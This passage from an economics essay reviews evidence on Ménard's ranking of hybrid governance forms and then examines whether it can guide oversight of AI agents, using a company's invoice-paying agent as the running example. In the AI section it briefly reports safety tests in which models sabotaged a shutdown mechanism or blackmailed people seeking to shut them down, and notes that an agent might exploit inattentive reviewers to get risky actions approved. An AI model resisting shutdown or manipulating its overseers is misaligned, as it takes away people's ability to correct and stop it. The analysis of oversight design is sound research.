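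| Research joint venture | A board that the parents appoint | The venture's own work | Money, staff and results |

The millers' entity has more power over its members than the label has over its own, and the millers also pool more, so a ranking orders these two correctly. The builder and the research venture are harder to rank. The builder can change a subcontractor's plans at a day's notice but owns nothing jointly with it. The venture's parents have combined valuable assets but can run the rest of their businesses as they like. Ranking one above the other requires first deciding whether control over daily work matters more than control over shared property.

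A ranking also gives incomplete advice. If coal quality at the yard starts to vary and Ménard's rule calls for a stronger centre, the partners could let the yard's manager decide whose coal goes first, transfer more machinery to joint ownership, or send inspectors into the mines. Each change strengthens the centre in some sense, but each solves a different problem. Inspectors help if a mine is hiding how much rock it loads, which joint ownership of the machinery would not reveal. If the mine is honest but its staff don't know how to sort coal, training may work better than any of these.

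Partners may also respond to a risk without moving up or down the ranking. Suppose the plant starts paying the mines for clean coal instead of by the tonne, and withdraws its inspectors. It has changed the incentives and the supervision, but the same people can still make binding decisions. A researcher who recorded only the form of central authority would see no response to the risk and might wrongly count the case against the matching rule.

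## Evidence on whether firms choose the predicted form

Economists have tested the matching rule on thousands of alliances, supply contracts and joint ventures. Most tested whether dependence and uncertainty predict the form partners choose. Fewer tested whether partners do worse when they choose a form the rule doesn't predict, which anyone using the rule as advice also needs to know. Nearly all compared only two or three forms, so each result covers only part of Ménard's ranking.

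### When alliance partners set up a joint company

Alliances are convenient for testing the rule because the partners can either sign a contract or set up a joint company, and they usually announce which they chose. Gulati and Singh (1998) used such announcements in *The architecture of cooperation*. Ménard describes their sample as 1,570 alliances that American, Japanese and European firms formed between 1970 and 1989 in biopharmaceuticals, new materials and cars. Gulati and Singh ranked the alliances by the strength of their hierarchical controls, from contracts without shared ownership, through minority shareholdings, to joint ventures.

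Gulati and Singh found that how much control the partners built in was influenced by how much work they expected coordination to take and how much they worried that a partner would take more than its share of the gains. Coordination takes more work when tasks depend on each other. A firm that designs an engine needs few meetings with a firm that only sells it, but many with a firm that has to redesign the gearbox every time the engine changes, even if the two trust each other completely.

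This result supports Ménard's view that partners need a central authority to prevent confusion as well as cheating. But partners' tasks can be interdependent even when their investments are not. The gearbox engineers, for example, may be able to use their skills and equipment just as well for another car maker. In that case, asset specificity is low and the matching rule gives less reason to form a joint company.

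Joanne Oxley's studies of technology alliances address the problem of incomplete contracts more directly. In 1997, Oxley found that firms were more likely to share ownership if the alliance had more members, covered a broader range of technology or combined several activities, all of which make a partner's work harder to specify and check. Also as predicted, firms relied less on shared ownership where the law protected intellectual property well.

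Sampson's *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances* examined similar conditions in 464 research alliances that makers of telecommunications equipment and their partners began between 1991 and 1993. The partners pooled their work under a contract in 399 of these alliances and set up a joint venture in the other 65. As in Oxley's studies, joint ventures were more common in alliances that had more than two members and in those trying to develop a new generation of technology. They were also less common where patent law was strong, but this effect disappeared once Sampson accounted for the courts and the rule of law in general. Firms may care less about patent law than about whether they can enforce any contract at all.

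Contrary to the prediction, alliances with narrow aims, such as adapting an existing product, also used joint ventures more often than those with moderately ambitious aims. Sampson suggests that narrow projects were complicated in another way, because more of them crossed national borders. This explanation may be right, but it was proposed after the result was known.

Sampson's statistical model classified 86% of the alliances correctly, but 86% of the alliances used contracts, so guessing "contract" every time would have done equally well. The conditions shift the odds of a joint venture, but they poorly predict which form a particular pair of firms will choose.

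### Dependence has a consistent but small effect

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and gives larger samples more weight. *Make, buy, or ally* (Geyskens, Steenkamp and Kumar, 2006) combined 200 studies of how firms organize their transactions, and *Organizing Around Transaction Costs* (Crook, Combs and colleagues) later combined 143. Both give their results as correlations corrected for measurement error. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

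Geyskens and her co-authors compared the market separately with two alternatives. The first, "hierarchical governance", includes both ownership by a single firm and contracts that give one firm authority over another. The second, "relational governance", consists of open-ended partnerships that rely on trust and shared expectations. Crook and his co-authors used a single scale that runs from market through hybrid to firm.

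| Condition | Geyskens and colleagues: hierarchical over market | Geyskens and colleagues: relational over market | Crook and colleagues: towards the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset specificity | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Uncertain volume | 0.04 | −0.27 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain technology | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain behaviour | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.24 |

The results for asset specificity are in the predicted direction in all three columns. If half of all transactions needed specialized assets and half used hierarchical governance, a correlation of 0.16 would mean that 58% of the specialized transactions used hierarchical governance, compared with 42% of the others.

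The correlation also varies widely between settings. Geyskens and her co-authors estimated that its true value has a standard deviation of 0.16, as large as the average correlation. If the values follow a bell curve, specificity has no effect or the opposite effect in about one setting in six. The researchers checked ten characteristics of the studies, including country, industry and date, but could not explain the variation.

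Even where the correlation is solid, fear of opportunism may not be the cause. Firms may also take control of a specialized asset because they can use it better themselves. Crook and colleagues separated studies of assets that were only specialized from studies of assets that were also rare and hard to copy, such as an unusual skill. The correlation was 0.10 for the first group and 0.19 for the second. A partner poses the same threat to the owner of a specialized machine whether or not competitors can buy one too, so the difference suggests that firms also seek control to gain an advantage over competitors. Crook and colleagues cite a study of restaurant chains in which this motive affected managers' decisions more than the fear of being exploited did.

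### Uncertainty does not work as a single condition

The results for uncertainty are less favourable to the rule. Researchers usually distinguish three kinds. The washing yard's owners may not know how much coal the power plant will need (volume), whether a new process will make their equipment obsolete (technology), or whether a mine has sorted its coal as promised (behaviour).

Uncertainty about behaviour is the only factor that leads firms towards more control in both meta-analyses. Crook and his co-authors find that it has twice the effect of asset specificity. This fits Ménard's argument that partners need a stronger centre when they cannot see what the others contribute.

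Technological uncertainty has almost no effect on firms' choices in one meta-analysis, and in the other it makes them more likely to buy on the market, the opposite of what the ranking predicts. Geyskens and her co-authors had expected this opposite effect, because a firm that buys on the market can drop a supplier whose technology falls behind, while a firm that owns the equipment is stuck with it. Ménard's concept of consequential uncertainty doesn't separate technological uncertainty from other kinds, and surely includes a technology that nobody can foresee.

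Ménard could answer that these studies mostly compare other forms with the market, while he is concerned with partners who have already rejected it. An uncertain technology might deter the yard's owners from building it, but once they have built it, they may still need a board to decide when to replace the equipment. The pooled results neither contradict nor support this version of the rule.

The evidence on Williamson's claim that disturbances harm hybrids most is mixed. In the comparison between relational governance and the market, all three kinds of uncertainty favour the market, as he predicted. But Crook and his co-authors found that firms facing uncertain volume were more likely to choose hybrids, with a correlation of 0.22. They attribute this to flexibility, since a firm that shares production with a partner loses less if demand falls. The two correlations are almost exact opposites,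 but the negative one, for relational governance, is based on only six samples and the positive one on only three. The categories also differ, because Crook and his co-authors counted joint ventures and franchises as hybrids, while relational governance is closer to the trust-based forms at the bottom of Ménard's ranking. Uncertainty might therefore weaken loose partnerships and favour tighter ones, roughly as Ménard expects, but nine samples are too few to establish this.

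Ménard's central claim is that dependence and uncertainty lead to strong control when both are present. Testing this requires a statistical interaction term, which shows whether one condition has more effect when the other is high. Among the studies Geyskens and colleagues collected, 21 reported such a test for hierarchical governance, and 10 of those found a significant interaction. Geyskens and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support a combined effect.

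That conclusion seems too pessimistic. They tested whether more than half of the studies had found an interaction. But if no interaction existed, chance alone would normally produce a significant result in only about one study out of 21, far fewer than the ten that found one. A stronger reason for doubt is that researchers often leave out tests that find nothing. It would take about 200 tests to produce ten significant results by chance, and nobody knows how many tests went unreported. The combined effect remains plausible, partly because interactions are hard to detect in small samples, but there is much less evidence for it than for the effect of dependence alone.

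### Why comparing results can mislead

If the matching rule is sound advice, partners who ignore it should do worse. This is hard to test because firms do not choose their forms at random.

Suppose some research projects are easy to describe in a contract and others are hard. An easy project produces 10 patents under a contract and 7 under a joint venture. A hard one produces 3 under a contract and 5 under a joint venture. If all partners choose correctly, every contract in the sample produces 10 patents and every joint venture produces 5. Each joint venture produces two more patents than the same partners would have produced under a contract, but a researcher who compared the two averages would wrongly conclude that joint ventures halve research output.

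Scott Masten pointed out in 1993 that the useful comparison is between a firm's results and the results the same firm would have had with another form. Nobody can observe the second set of results, which economists call the selection problem, so researchers have to estimate them.

Adjusting for each project's difficulty helps, but only as far as researchers can measure that difficulty. For example, two firms might choose a contract for a hard project because their research directors have worked together for years. If the project goes well, a researcher who doesn't know this might conclude that the form makes no difference.

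Sampson tried to deal with this in two steps. Sampson first used the model of choice described above to estimate each alliance's probability of using a joint venture, which served as a measure of how risky a mere contract would be. Sampson then estimated the firms' later patents separately for contracts and joint ventures, adding a correction term for unobserved factors that might have affected both the choice and the results. With these estimates, Sampson could calculate how a typical firm that had chosen the "wrong" form would have done with the other one. The table gives the estimated number of patents over four years, with more weight for patents that later inventors cited.

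| Risk of relying on a contract | Under a contract | Under a joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 107 | 26 |
| High | 109 | 113 |

In both rows, the form that the rule recommends does better. Sampson reports an overall gain of 62% from choosing it, found by adding the two rows to get 220 patents for the recommended forms and 135 for the others. The low-risk row accounts for 81 of the 85 extra patents. Firms lost a great deal by setting up a joint venture they did not need, but hardly anything by relying on a contract when the risk was high. With a different dividing line between low and high risk, the loss in high-risk alliances rises from 4% to 12%, which is still small.

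These figures are good evidence against giving a central authority more power than the work requires, but weak evidence that risky work requires a strong one. The high-risk row is also probably based on few alliances. Only 14% of the sample used joint ventures, so the model can't have given many alliances a high probability of using one.

Sampson offers several reasons for the imbalance. A joint board takes longer to decide and may reject unusual ideas, which is especially harmful in research. Partners under a contract can protect themselves informally, for instance by giving each firm a separate stage of the work so that neither sees all of the other's knowledge. Joint ventures may also take on longer projects whose patents arrive after the four years, in which case the figures exaggerate their harm. The measure is also rough because it counts all of a firm's patents, not only those from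 the alliance. The balance could be different in manufacturing or supply, which depend less on new ideas and more on reliable delivery.

Other estimates of the benefit are modest. Crook and colleagues found only five studies of how a good match relates to performance whose results they could combine, and the average correlation was 0.13. They note that the true effect may be larger, because firms that choose very badly may fail before anyone studies them.

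Geyskens and colleagues reported an effect on performance of 0.10 for hierarchical governance and 0.44 for relational governance, and interpreted both figures as support for matching. But their calculation relates performance to the form of governance without separating firms that needed that form from firms that did not, so it would give a positive result even if close partnerships worked better for every firm. The larger figure is also doubtful because many of the studies behind it asked managers to rate both the relationship and its success, and a manager who is pleased with a partner is likely to rate both highly.

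### Three forms in one poultry industry

Ménard's own study of French poultry, published in 1996, fits the rule poorly. It covers high-quality producers, who sell under an official label and follow detailed requirements attached to their contracts. Large groups of farmers send representatives to negotiate prices in advance with processors and retailers, and to divide the gains afterwards.

Ménard compared a loose network, a cooperative system and a nearly integrated group that sold similar products. All three kept their market shares through more than twenty years of competition, although under the rule we would expect them to settle on similar forms.

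Ménard thinks history explains part of this. A group that began as a cooperative has members, buildings and habits that suit a cooperative, and changing them is expensive. Suppose a new form would save the group 1 a year but cost 8 to introduce. Managers who expect conditions to change within five years will keep the old form. Over twenty years the saving would reach 20, so a group with any foresight should have made the change. If we ignore interest, the old form could last that long only if the new one would save less than 0.4 a year. A slightly inferior form can therefore survive for decades because of a group's history, but a much worse one probably can't.

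Small differences in cost, like those in the earlier worked example, may also have helped the three forms to coexist, but this explanation suits neighbouring forms best. Raynaud, Schnaider and Saes point out in *Surveying the Economics of Plural Modes of Organization* that two forms are equally good only where their cost curves cross. In poultry, the forms ranged from nearly a market to nearly a firm. If two such extremes are equally good, a form between them is usually better, and the groups at the extremes should have moved towards it. In the worked example, trust and a formal governing body both cost 9.5 when dependence multiplied by uncertainty is 7.5, but a leading firm costs only 8.

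Another explanation is growing demand, since Ménard reports that all three arrangements profited from the public's increasing taste for good poultry. When sales are rising, even a badly organized group can make money. A long fall in demand would be a stricter test, because the group with the highest costs should then be the first to reorganize or close.

The three groups may also have differed in ways that the study's broad description leaves out. If one group's farmers could easily switch to ordinary chickens and another's could not, their dependence differed, and under the rule their forms should differ too. This defence, like the earlier suggestion of hidden human assets, is weak unless someone measures the difference. On the evidence available, the poultry case counts against the idea that conditions determine one best form, but it fits the looser claim that they rule out forms that are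 much too expensive.

### Firms that use two forms at once

A firm may also use several forms for the same purpose. The Brazilian paper company Suzano grows some of its eucalyptus and buys the rest. Most franchise chains own some outlets and franchise others. Raynaud and colleagues reviewed the research on such mixtures and concluded that most of the evidence shows they are stable, rather than just a transition from one form to another.

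This is a problem for the matching rule as economists usually state it, because the rule assigns one form to each set of conditions. It is less of a problem for the idea that firms try to reduce governance costs, because most of the reasons that Raynaud and his co-authors found for mixing forms involve such savings. For example, franchisors gain a benchmark by running some outlets themselves. The two forms together may cost less than either alone, and comparing their separate cost curves cannot show this.

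Statistical studies that record a mixture of making and buying as just one or the other make firms' decisions look more clear-cut than they are. In an early and influential study of car components, Monteverde and Teece recorded each part as made or bought according to how the car maker obtained most of its supply. If a company made most of its door handles and bought the rest, they recorded the handles as made.

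This explanation does not apply directly to poultry, where the three forms belonged to rival groups. The loose network gained nothing from having an integrated competitor, or at least nothing its members had planned.

### How much of the ranking researchers have tested

No large study has yet compared all four of Ménard's forms. Geyskens and colleagues wanted to find out when firms prefer hierarchical to relational governance, which would have been the closest to a comparison of the ranking's upper and lower parts, but they found too few results to combine. Crook and his co-authors used a scale that treats all hybrids as one step. Macher and his co-authors recently analyzed millions of observations of American rail shipments, but they compared contracts with published rates.

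Gulati and Singh's three kinds of alliance and Sampson's two are closer to the ranking, because all are forms of cooperation between separate firms. Both studies support placing the joint venture at the top. But they put all contractual alliances into one category, although such an alliance may rely on trust, shared conventions or one dominant member, so they cannot show whether partners with more at stake prefer a leading firm to a relational network.

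The evidence for those middle steps consists mainly of case studies. Ménard cites several suggesting that partners use more formal methods to divide their gains when the results of their work are less certain. He also cites Raynaud, Sauvée and Valceschini, who compared food supply chains in seven European countries and found arrangements similar to the millers' brand and the vegetable growers' committee, so such bodies are probably not peculiar to France. To support the matching rule, however, researchers also need to show that food chains with less dependence and uncertainty manage without such bodies.

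A proper test would measure dependence and uncertainty before the partners choose a form, because a strong centre can create dependence. Farmers who join a brand with strict rules may buy equipment that is useless elsewhere, and a researcher who studies them ten years later could mistake their dependence for the reason the brand has a strong centre. The test would also have to include partners who need but distrust each other, since Ménard disagrees with Provan and Kenis about these cases. Records of which form such groups chose and how well they did would help to show whether a governing body can work without trust.

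## The argument for using the ranking to design AI oversight

The evidence on the matching rule comes entirely from human organizations. Extending the rule to AI takes a separate argument, because an AI system is neither a company nor a person who signs contracts. The argument has four premises:

1. Instructions to an AI system are incomplete contracts.
2. Designers can order oversight arrangements by the strength of a central authority.
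3. Dependence and uncertainty have measurable counterparts in the use of AI.
4. The matching rule still holds when AI systems are involved.

An oversight arrangement sets which decisions an AI system makes, which its supervisors make, and how the system is checked and corrected. If all four premises are true, a company could measure its dependence and uncertainty, then use the ranking to determine how strong a central authority it needs.

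No published work appears to apply Ménard's ranking to AI oversight. A few recent papers use transaction cost economics to study related questions, and they are relevant mainly to the third premise.

### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools, to pay its suppliers. It tells the agent to pay every valid invoice by the due date. Then a supplier writes that its bank account has changed, and the instructions give no guidance on whether to believe the message. The company adds a rule about bank accounts. A month later, another supplier delivers half an order and bills for all of it, which the new rule doesn't cover.

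In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared this problem to incomplete contracting. The designer of an AI system cannot specify the right reward for every situation, so the reward has gaps like those in the coal contract. People manage with incomplete contracts because law and culture supply terms that nobody wrote down. A clerk told to pay every invoice knows not to pay an obvious forgery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on AI systems that could fill gaps in the same way.

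Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, add that nobody can be sure what goal a trained system is pursuing. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and the model also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin.

The first premise is right about the gaps, but gaps in a contract are dangerous mainly because the other party may exploit them. An agent that pays a forged invoice has probably misjudged it and gained nothing. Hadfield and Koh suggest that designers could in principle build agents with no inclination to shirk, which would make much monitoring unnecessary. They doubt, however, that anyone can yet take an agent's goals for granted.

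Ménard traces the need for control to both opportunism and failures of coordination. Using an honest but fallible agent removes only the first reason, but it also changes which controls are useful. The French millers' threat of expulsion deters cheating but doesn't prevent honest mistakes, while a second check of the bank details can catch both.

### Central authority and human control

The second premise is true of groups of AI agents. In the loosest groups, each agent does its own task and adjusts to the others' results. In slightly tighter groups, all the agents follow shared rules. An orchestrator, an AI agent that divides a task among other agents and collects or checks their work, resembles a leading firm. A separate body that decides what each agent may do resembles a formal governing body. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose such a body,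 an outside one that would test an agent and issue a certificate capping its autonomy. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent received new tools or moved to a new environment.

But a stronger centre does not always mean more human control, because the centre can itself be an AI system. Suppose the company now uses four AI agents, which read invoices, match them with orders, check bank details and send payments. The agents often delay each other, so the company wants a stronger centre. It could put a finance manager in charge or install an AI orchestrator. The manager would increase human control, but the orchestrator might reduce it by settling questions that staff used to see.

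Central authority and human control are therefore two separate axes, which give four combinations.

| | People make the important decisions | AI systems make them |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong centre** | A finance manager directs four agents and approves each payment | An orchestrator directs the agents and releases payments, while staff read a log |
| **Weak centre** | Buyers at twenty companies each approve their own agent's offers to the others | Trading programs at many firms react to one another's orders |

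In the lower left combination, every agent has a human supervisor, but nobody controls what the twenty agents do together. The lower right combination can fail very quickly. Hadfield and Koh cite research on the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the crash worse.

The two axes are easy to confuse because people call both "control". Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a human or another AI agent. The agent that reads invoices could therefore have the lowest level of autonomy, acting only when its user tells it to, even though its user is an orchestrator that no person supervises.

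At most, the company can use Ménard's rule to decide how strong the centre should be. Experiments with teams of AI agents can show how well an orchestrator does the centre's job, but the company still has to decide which of the centre's decisions a person should make.

### Levels of autonomy and Article 14

Most published scales of AI autonomy describe human control. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment by remote control. Feng and colleagues use five levels, each named after the user's role:

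- **Operator:** the user directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- **Collaborator:** the two plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time.
- **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences.
- **Approver:** the agent asks only when it is stuck or needs permission for an important action.
- **Observer:** the user can only watch a log and switch the agent off.

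They stress that the level is a design choice. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a simple one run unsupervised on an easy task.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) instead ranks agents by what they are allowed to do. At A0 the agent only observes, at A1 it recommends, at A2 it acts after human approval, at A3 it acts alone within limits, and at A4 it delegates authority to other agents. The two scales classify the payments agent quite differently.

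| Arrangement | Feng and colleagues | A0 to A4 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent suggests payments when a clerk asks, and the clerk makes them | 1 | A1 |
| The agent does all the work, but a person approves each payment | 4 | A2 |
| The agent pays within a limit, and staff can only watch or switch it off | 5 | A3 |
| As above, and the agent also delegates payments to other agents | 5 | A4 |

Feng and colleagues rank agents by how much of the work the user shares, which puts an agent that needs approval for every payment second from the top. The same agent is in the middle of the second scale, which ranks agents by what they can do without permission. The second scale seems more useful for payments, because most of the harm comes from the transfer itself. An agent at A4, the top level of that scale, may also be a strong central authority for the agents below it, so the two axes, autonomy and strength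 of central authority, interact.

Other scales combine a system's independence from oversight with the range of tasks it can do. One in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, starts with systems that can do a single automated task and ends with systems that do every task without oversight. An agent that paid the same rent each month with no supervision would be near the bottom of that scale but at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale.

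*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses Feng and colleagues' levels to classify risk and pairs higher levels with more rigorous controls. This approach resembles the matching rule, except that it takes the agent's autonomy as given. A company that is still deciding how much autonomy to grant needs a rule based on something other than the agent's autonomy.

The EU's AI Act sets minimum requirements instead of levels. Its rule on human oversight, given in the European Commission's *Article 14* (July 2026 version), covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing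 and border control. An agent at Feng and colleagues' fifth level would probably not meet these requirements, because its overseers have only an off-switch, which doesn't let them reverse an individual decision.

Article 14 also contains a kind of matching rule, since oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The rule covers only human control. It does not mention dependence or address whether several AI agents should work under an orchestrator.

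According to the CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, the high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 in a list of sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as toys and lifts. Datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* lists the eight areas, which include employment and law enforcement but not payments to suppliers, so the company would normally have to design its own oversight.

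### Human control on paper

A person who approves every payment may still control very little. Suppose the agent sends 960 payments a day to one reviewer, who has 30 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. If it takes five minutes to recognize a forged invoice, the reviewer can examine only 96 payments properly. A reviewer who picks them at random will catch about one forgery in ten.

The company could instead let the agent make the routine payments and send the reviewer the 96 most suspicious ones. If those contained half of the forgeries, the reviewer would catch that half. This would stop five times as many forgeries, even though human control would formally cover only a tenth of the payments instead of all of them.

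Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poor design can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. They write that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to change it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, similarly describe reviewers who lack time, evidence or authority. Feng and colleagues add that an agent with its own goals might exploit an inattentive user to get risky actions approved.

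Control can also move to the AI system without any formal change. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, gives the example of a hospital where AI sets the default order in which patients are seen and clinicians have limited power to override it. The hospital may still describe these decisions as human-led.

A company should therefore judge human control by its effects. For example, it could add 20 forged invoices to the reviewer's queue. If the reviewer stops only three, human approval is a weak safeguard, even if the procedure requires it. The company would also need to test other kinds of oversight separately. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds: correcting single outputs as they appear, studying many outputs and redesigning the system, and enforcing legal and contractual duties. An accountant who never stops a payment in time might still notice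 after a month that the agent mishandles one supplier's discounts, and have its instructions changed.

More human control is not always better, even when it is real. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own, and Jadad mentions defence against cyberattacks, where people may be too slow to help.

### Measuring dependence and uncertainty

The papers closest to the third premise judge the conditions in general terms and do not measure them for a particular system. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) rates the work of checking AI-generated documents as high in asset specificity, uncertainty and frequency, and concludes that organizations should govern it by hierarchy rather than through a market.

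Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, starts from similar conditions but recommends something closer to a contract. Farrag rates AI coding tools as high in both asset specificity and uncertainty about behaviour, and proposes that programmers control them with precise specifications and automatic tests. Farrag reports that no earlier work had applied transaction cost economics to governing such tools. The evidence for the proposal includes a four-month pilot study with three teams, which Farrag calls illustrative.

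Both recommendations may be right for their own settings. A good test can show within seconds whether a program calculates a tax correctly, but somebody has to read a medical note to know whether it describes the patient accurately. Uncertainty therefore depends on the available checks as well as the AI system, and it falls when someone invents an easier check.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) come closest to proposing a matching rule, in *Redrawing the AI Map*. They ask how much effort it takes to verify an AI system's output and whether responsibility for that output can pass to another organization. If verification takes little effort and responsibility can pass, they expect a company to buy the work as a component. Otherwise, they expect the organization responsible for the result to keep control of the evidence, review and approval. Some work can be divided into both kinds. For example, a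 company can buy software that scores the risk of dealing with a supplier, while its own staff remain responsible for approving the supplier.

The cost of verification is close to Ménard's consequential uncertainty, but responsibility is different from dependence. A company that could easily replace its accounting software is still responsible for its accounts. Hydari and Muzaffar also explain which organization keeps control rather than how strong a central authority the parties need. They present their six cases as illustrations, not tests.

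Two other papers are less closely related. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) adds model errors, gaps in audit records and the burden of human intervention to the usual list of transaction costs. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) combines a theory of the firm with Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources.

For the payments agent, the company could collect its own measures. The results here are invented.

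| Condition | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Cost of replacing the agent, compared with its yearly price | €60,000 against €40,000 |
| Dependence | Payments that staff could not make on time without it | 80% |
| Uncertainty | Invoices in a sample that the instructions do not cover | 20 of 500 |
| Uncertainty | Payments in the sample that two experienced clerks cannot judge, even with all the records | 5 of 500 |

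The third measure overstates consequential uncertainty, because some of the gaps are easy to close. If 15 of the 20 invoices involve changed bank details, one new rule can cover them. The other five, or 1% of the sample, might be disputes over damaged or partial deliveries that no short rule would settle.

The fourth measure is indirect. It records only how often good judges are unable to decide, because nobody can count errors they can't recognize. Sampling can also miss rare events. If one payment in 5,000 is fraudulent, a sample of 500 has about a 90% chance of containing no fraud, so the company would need to add invented cases to find out how the agent handles fraud.

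Both measures of dependence are also one-sided, while Ménard's rule concerns *mutual* dependence. The company would find it hard to replace the agent, but the firm that sells the service may have thousands of other customers, and the agent itself has made no investment it could lose.

### Whether an AI system can be a partner

This gap leads to the most serious objection to the argument's fourth premise. Unlike a partner in a hybrid, the payments agent owns nothing, has no legal right to leave, and gets no share of the company's profit. Whoever controls the underlying model can retrain it by fiat. Judged by the right to leave, which is Ménard's own test, the agent resembles a division of a firm, or perhaps a machine the firm uses, so his ranking of hybrids would not apply to it.

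Several problems that a central authority solves are also absent. The company and the agent do not have to agree on how to divide the gains, because the agent takes no share. Unlike Toyota with its suppliers, the company does not have to reassure the agent that it will be treated fairly before the agent will make an effort.

The law could make AI agents more like partners. Hadfield and Koh discuss granting agents legal personhood, which would let them sue and be sued. Agents would then need assets in their own name that a court could seize to pay damages. The alternative is to register every agent to a person or company that is responsible for its actions. Hadfield and Koh point out that this fits poorly with existing law, which rarely holds people liable for what they could not foresee or control. They noted in 2025 that the systems for identifying and registering agents did not yet exist.

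An AI system's owner has the right to command it even when it disobeys. Hadfield and Koh cite safety tests from 2025 in which one OpenAI model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and an Anthropic model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Fiat over AI may therefore be weaker than it sounds, but disobedience doesn't make a system a partner, any more than stealing makes an employee a shareholder. The owner needs better ways to make its commands effective.

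The best defence of the fourth premise is that the real parties are the organizations behind the agent. Suppose a developer trains the model, a software firm deploys it in a payments service, and the company uses the service. The company can change the agent's instructions and cut off its access to the bank, but it cannot retrain the model. The developer can retrain the model but has no authority over the company's payments. If a new version starts to treat partial deliveries differently, none of the three can impose a decision on the other two. The mines and the power plant are in a similar position.

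The reply works only for some arrangements. A company that pays a monthly fee for a standard service is buying on a market. It forms a hybrid in Ménard's sense if it also pools something with the provider, for example by contributing records of its past disputes to improve the service and sharing the decision about who may use the result. A company that runs a freely available model on its own computers, with its own engineers, keeps everything inside one firm.

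Where the reply does work, Ménard's warning that a leading firm may capture information also applies. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that an orchestrator's owner can see what users ask for, which specialist services the orchestrator calls and which results satisfy users. The owner may learn enough to replace those services with its own.

The reply also changes the conclusion that the argument can support. The matching rule would apply to the relations among developer, deployer and user, and to larger arrangements that include evaluators and governments, but it would not determine how closely a person should supervise the agent.

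### Choosing an arrangement for the payments agent

The company can decide most of the supervision by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. At €30 an hour for a clerk, a five-minute review costs €2.50. Suppose that the average payment is €2,000, that a wrong payment is lost entirely, and that a review catches half of the wrong ones. If one in 4,000 routine payments is wrong, a review saves €0.25 on average, which is less than it costs. If one in 50 payments to a changed bank account is wrong, reviewing such a payment saves €20 on average.

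Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a similar gradation, in which low-risk actions run automatically, medium-risk ones need human confirmation with the evidence on display, and high-risk ones need independent verification. For the payments agent, it might look like this:

| Payment | Who decides | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Matches an order, goes to a known account and is below €5,000 | The agent | Staff examine a weekly sample |
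| Does not match the order | A clerk, who sees the order and the delivery record | The finance manager looks for patterns each month |
| Goes to a new or changed account, or is €5,000 or more | A clerk and a second employee | They call the supplier on a number already on file |

Clerks will keep finding cases that the table does not cover and may add their own instructions to the agent. Hydari and Muzaffar call the resulting burden "rule debt", because the company eventually has to find, test and reconcile rules that nobody officially owns. Giving each rule an owner and a record of changes would keep this burden small.

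This design used neither dependence nor the ranking. A competent auditor could have produced it from the costs of errors and checks, without knowing Ménard's work.

Dependence matters more in deciding who controls changes to the service. The company relies on the agent for 80% of its payments, so an update that made the agent less accurate could harm the company. If updates are rare and predictable, a contract can require a month's notice and a test on old invoices. If updates are frequent and have effects that are hard to predict, Ménard's rule suggests a stronger centre, such as a joint committee of the company, the software firm and the developer that can delay an update until it passes the tests.

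A small customer is unlikely to get such a committee, because the other two firms hardly depend on that customer. It may do better to reduce its own dependence. Suppose keeping a second service ready costs €10,000 a year and cuts the cost of switching from €60,000 to €15,000. The expense is worthwhile if the chance of having to switch in a given year is above 22%. Several hundred customers together might have enough influence to get a committee, much as the French vegetable growers now negotiate through their producers' organizations.

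## Experiments on central authority in teams of AI agents

Unlike researchers who study firms, researchers who study AI agents can give several teams the same task, model and tools and change only who makes the decisions. This removes the selection problem that weakened the comparisons of research alliances.

All the agents in a team have the same owner, and none keeps a share of the gains. The results are therefore relevant to Ménard's claim that a centre prevents coordination failures, but hardly relevant to his claim that it restrains opportunism.

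The experiments also measure different outcomes. Performance is how well a team completes its task. Safety is whether the result avoids harm, even when a harmful choice would serve another goal. No person worked in any of the teams, so the experiments do not measure human control, which is whether people can see, correct and stop what the agents do.

### Five ways to organize the same work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a set of tasks and one of five architectures. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six sets of tasks covering financial analysis, web research, office work, planning, software repair and command-line work. Teams and single agents had about the same total computation budget, so a team could not do better simply by using more computation.

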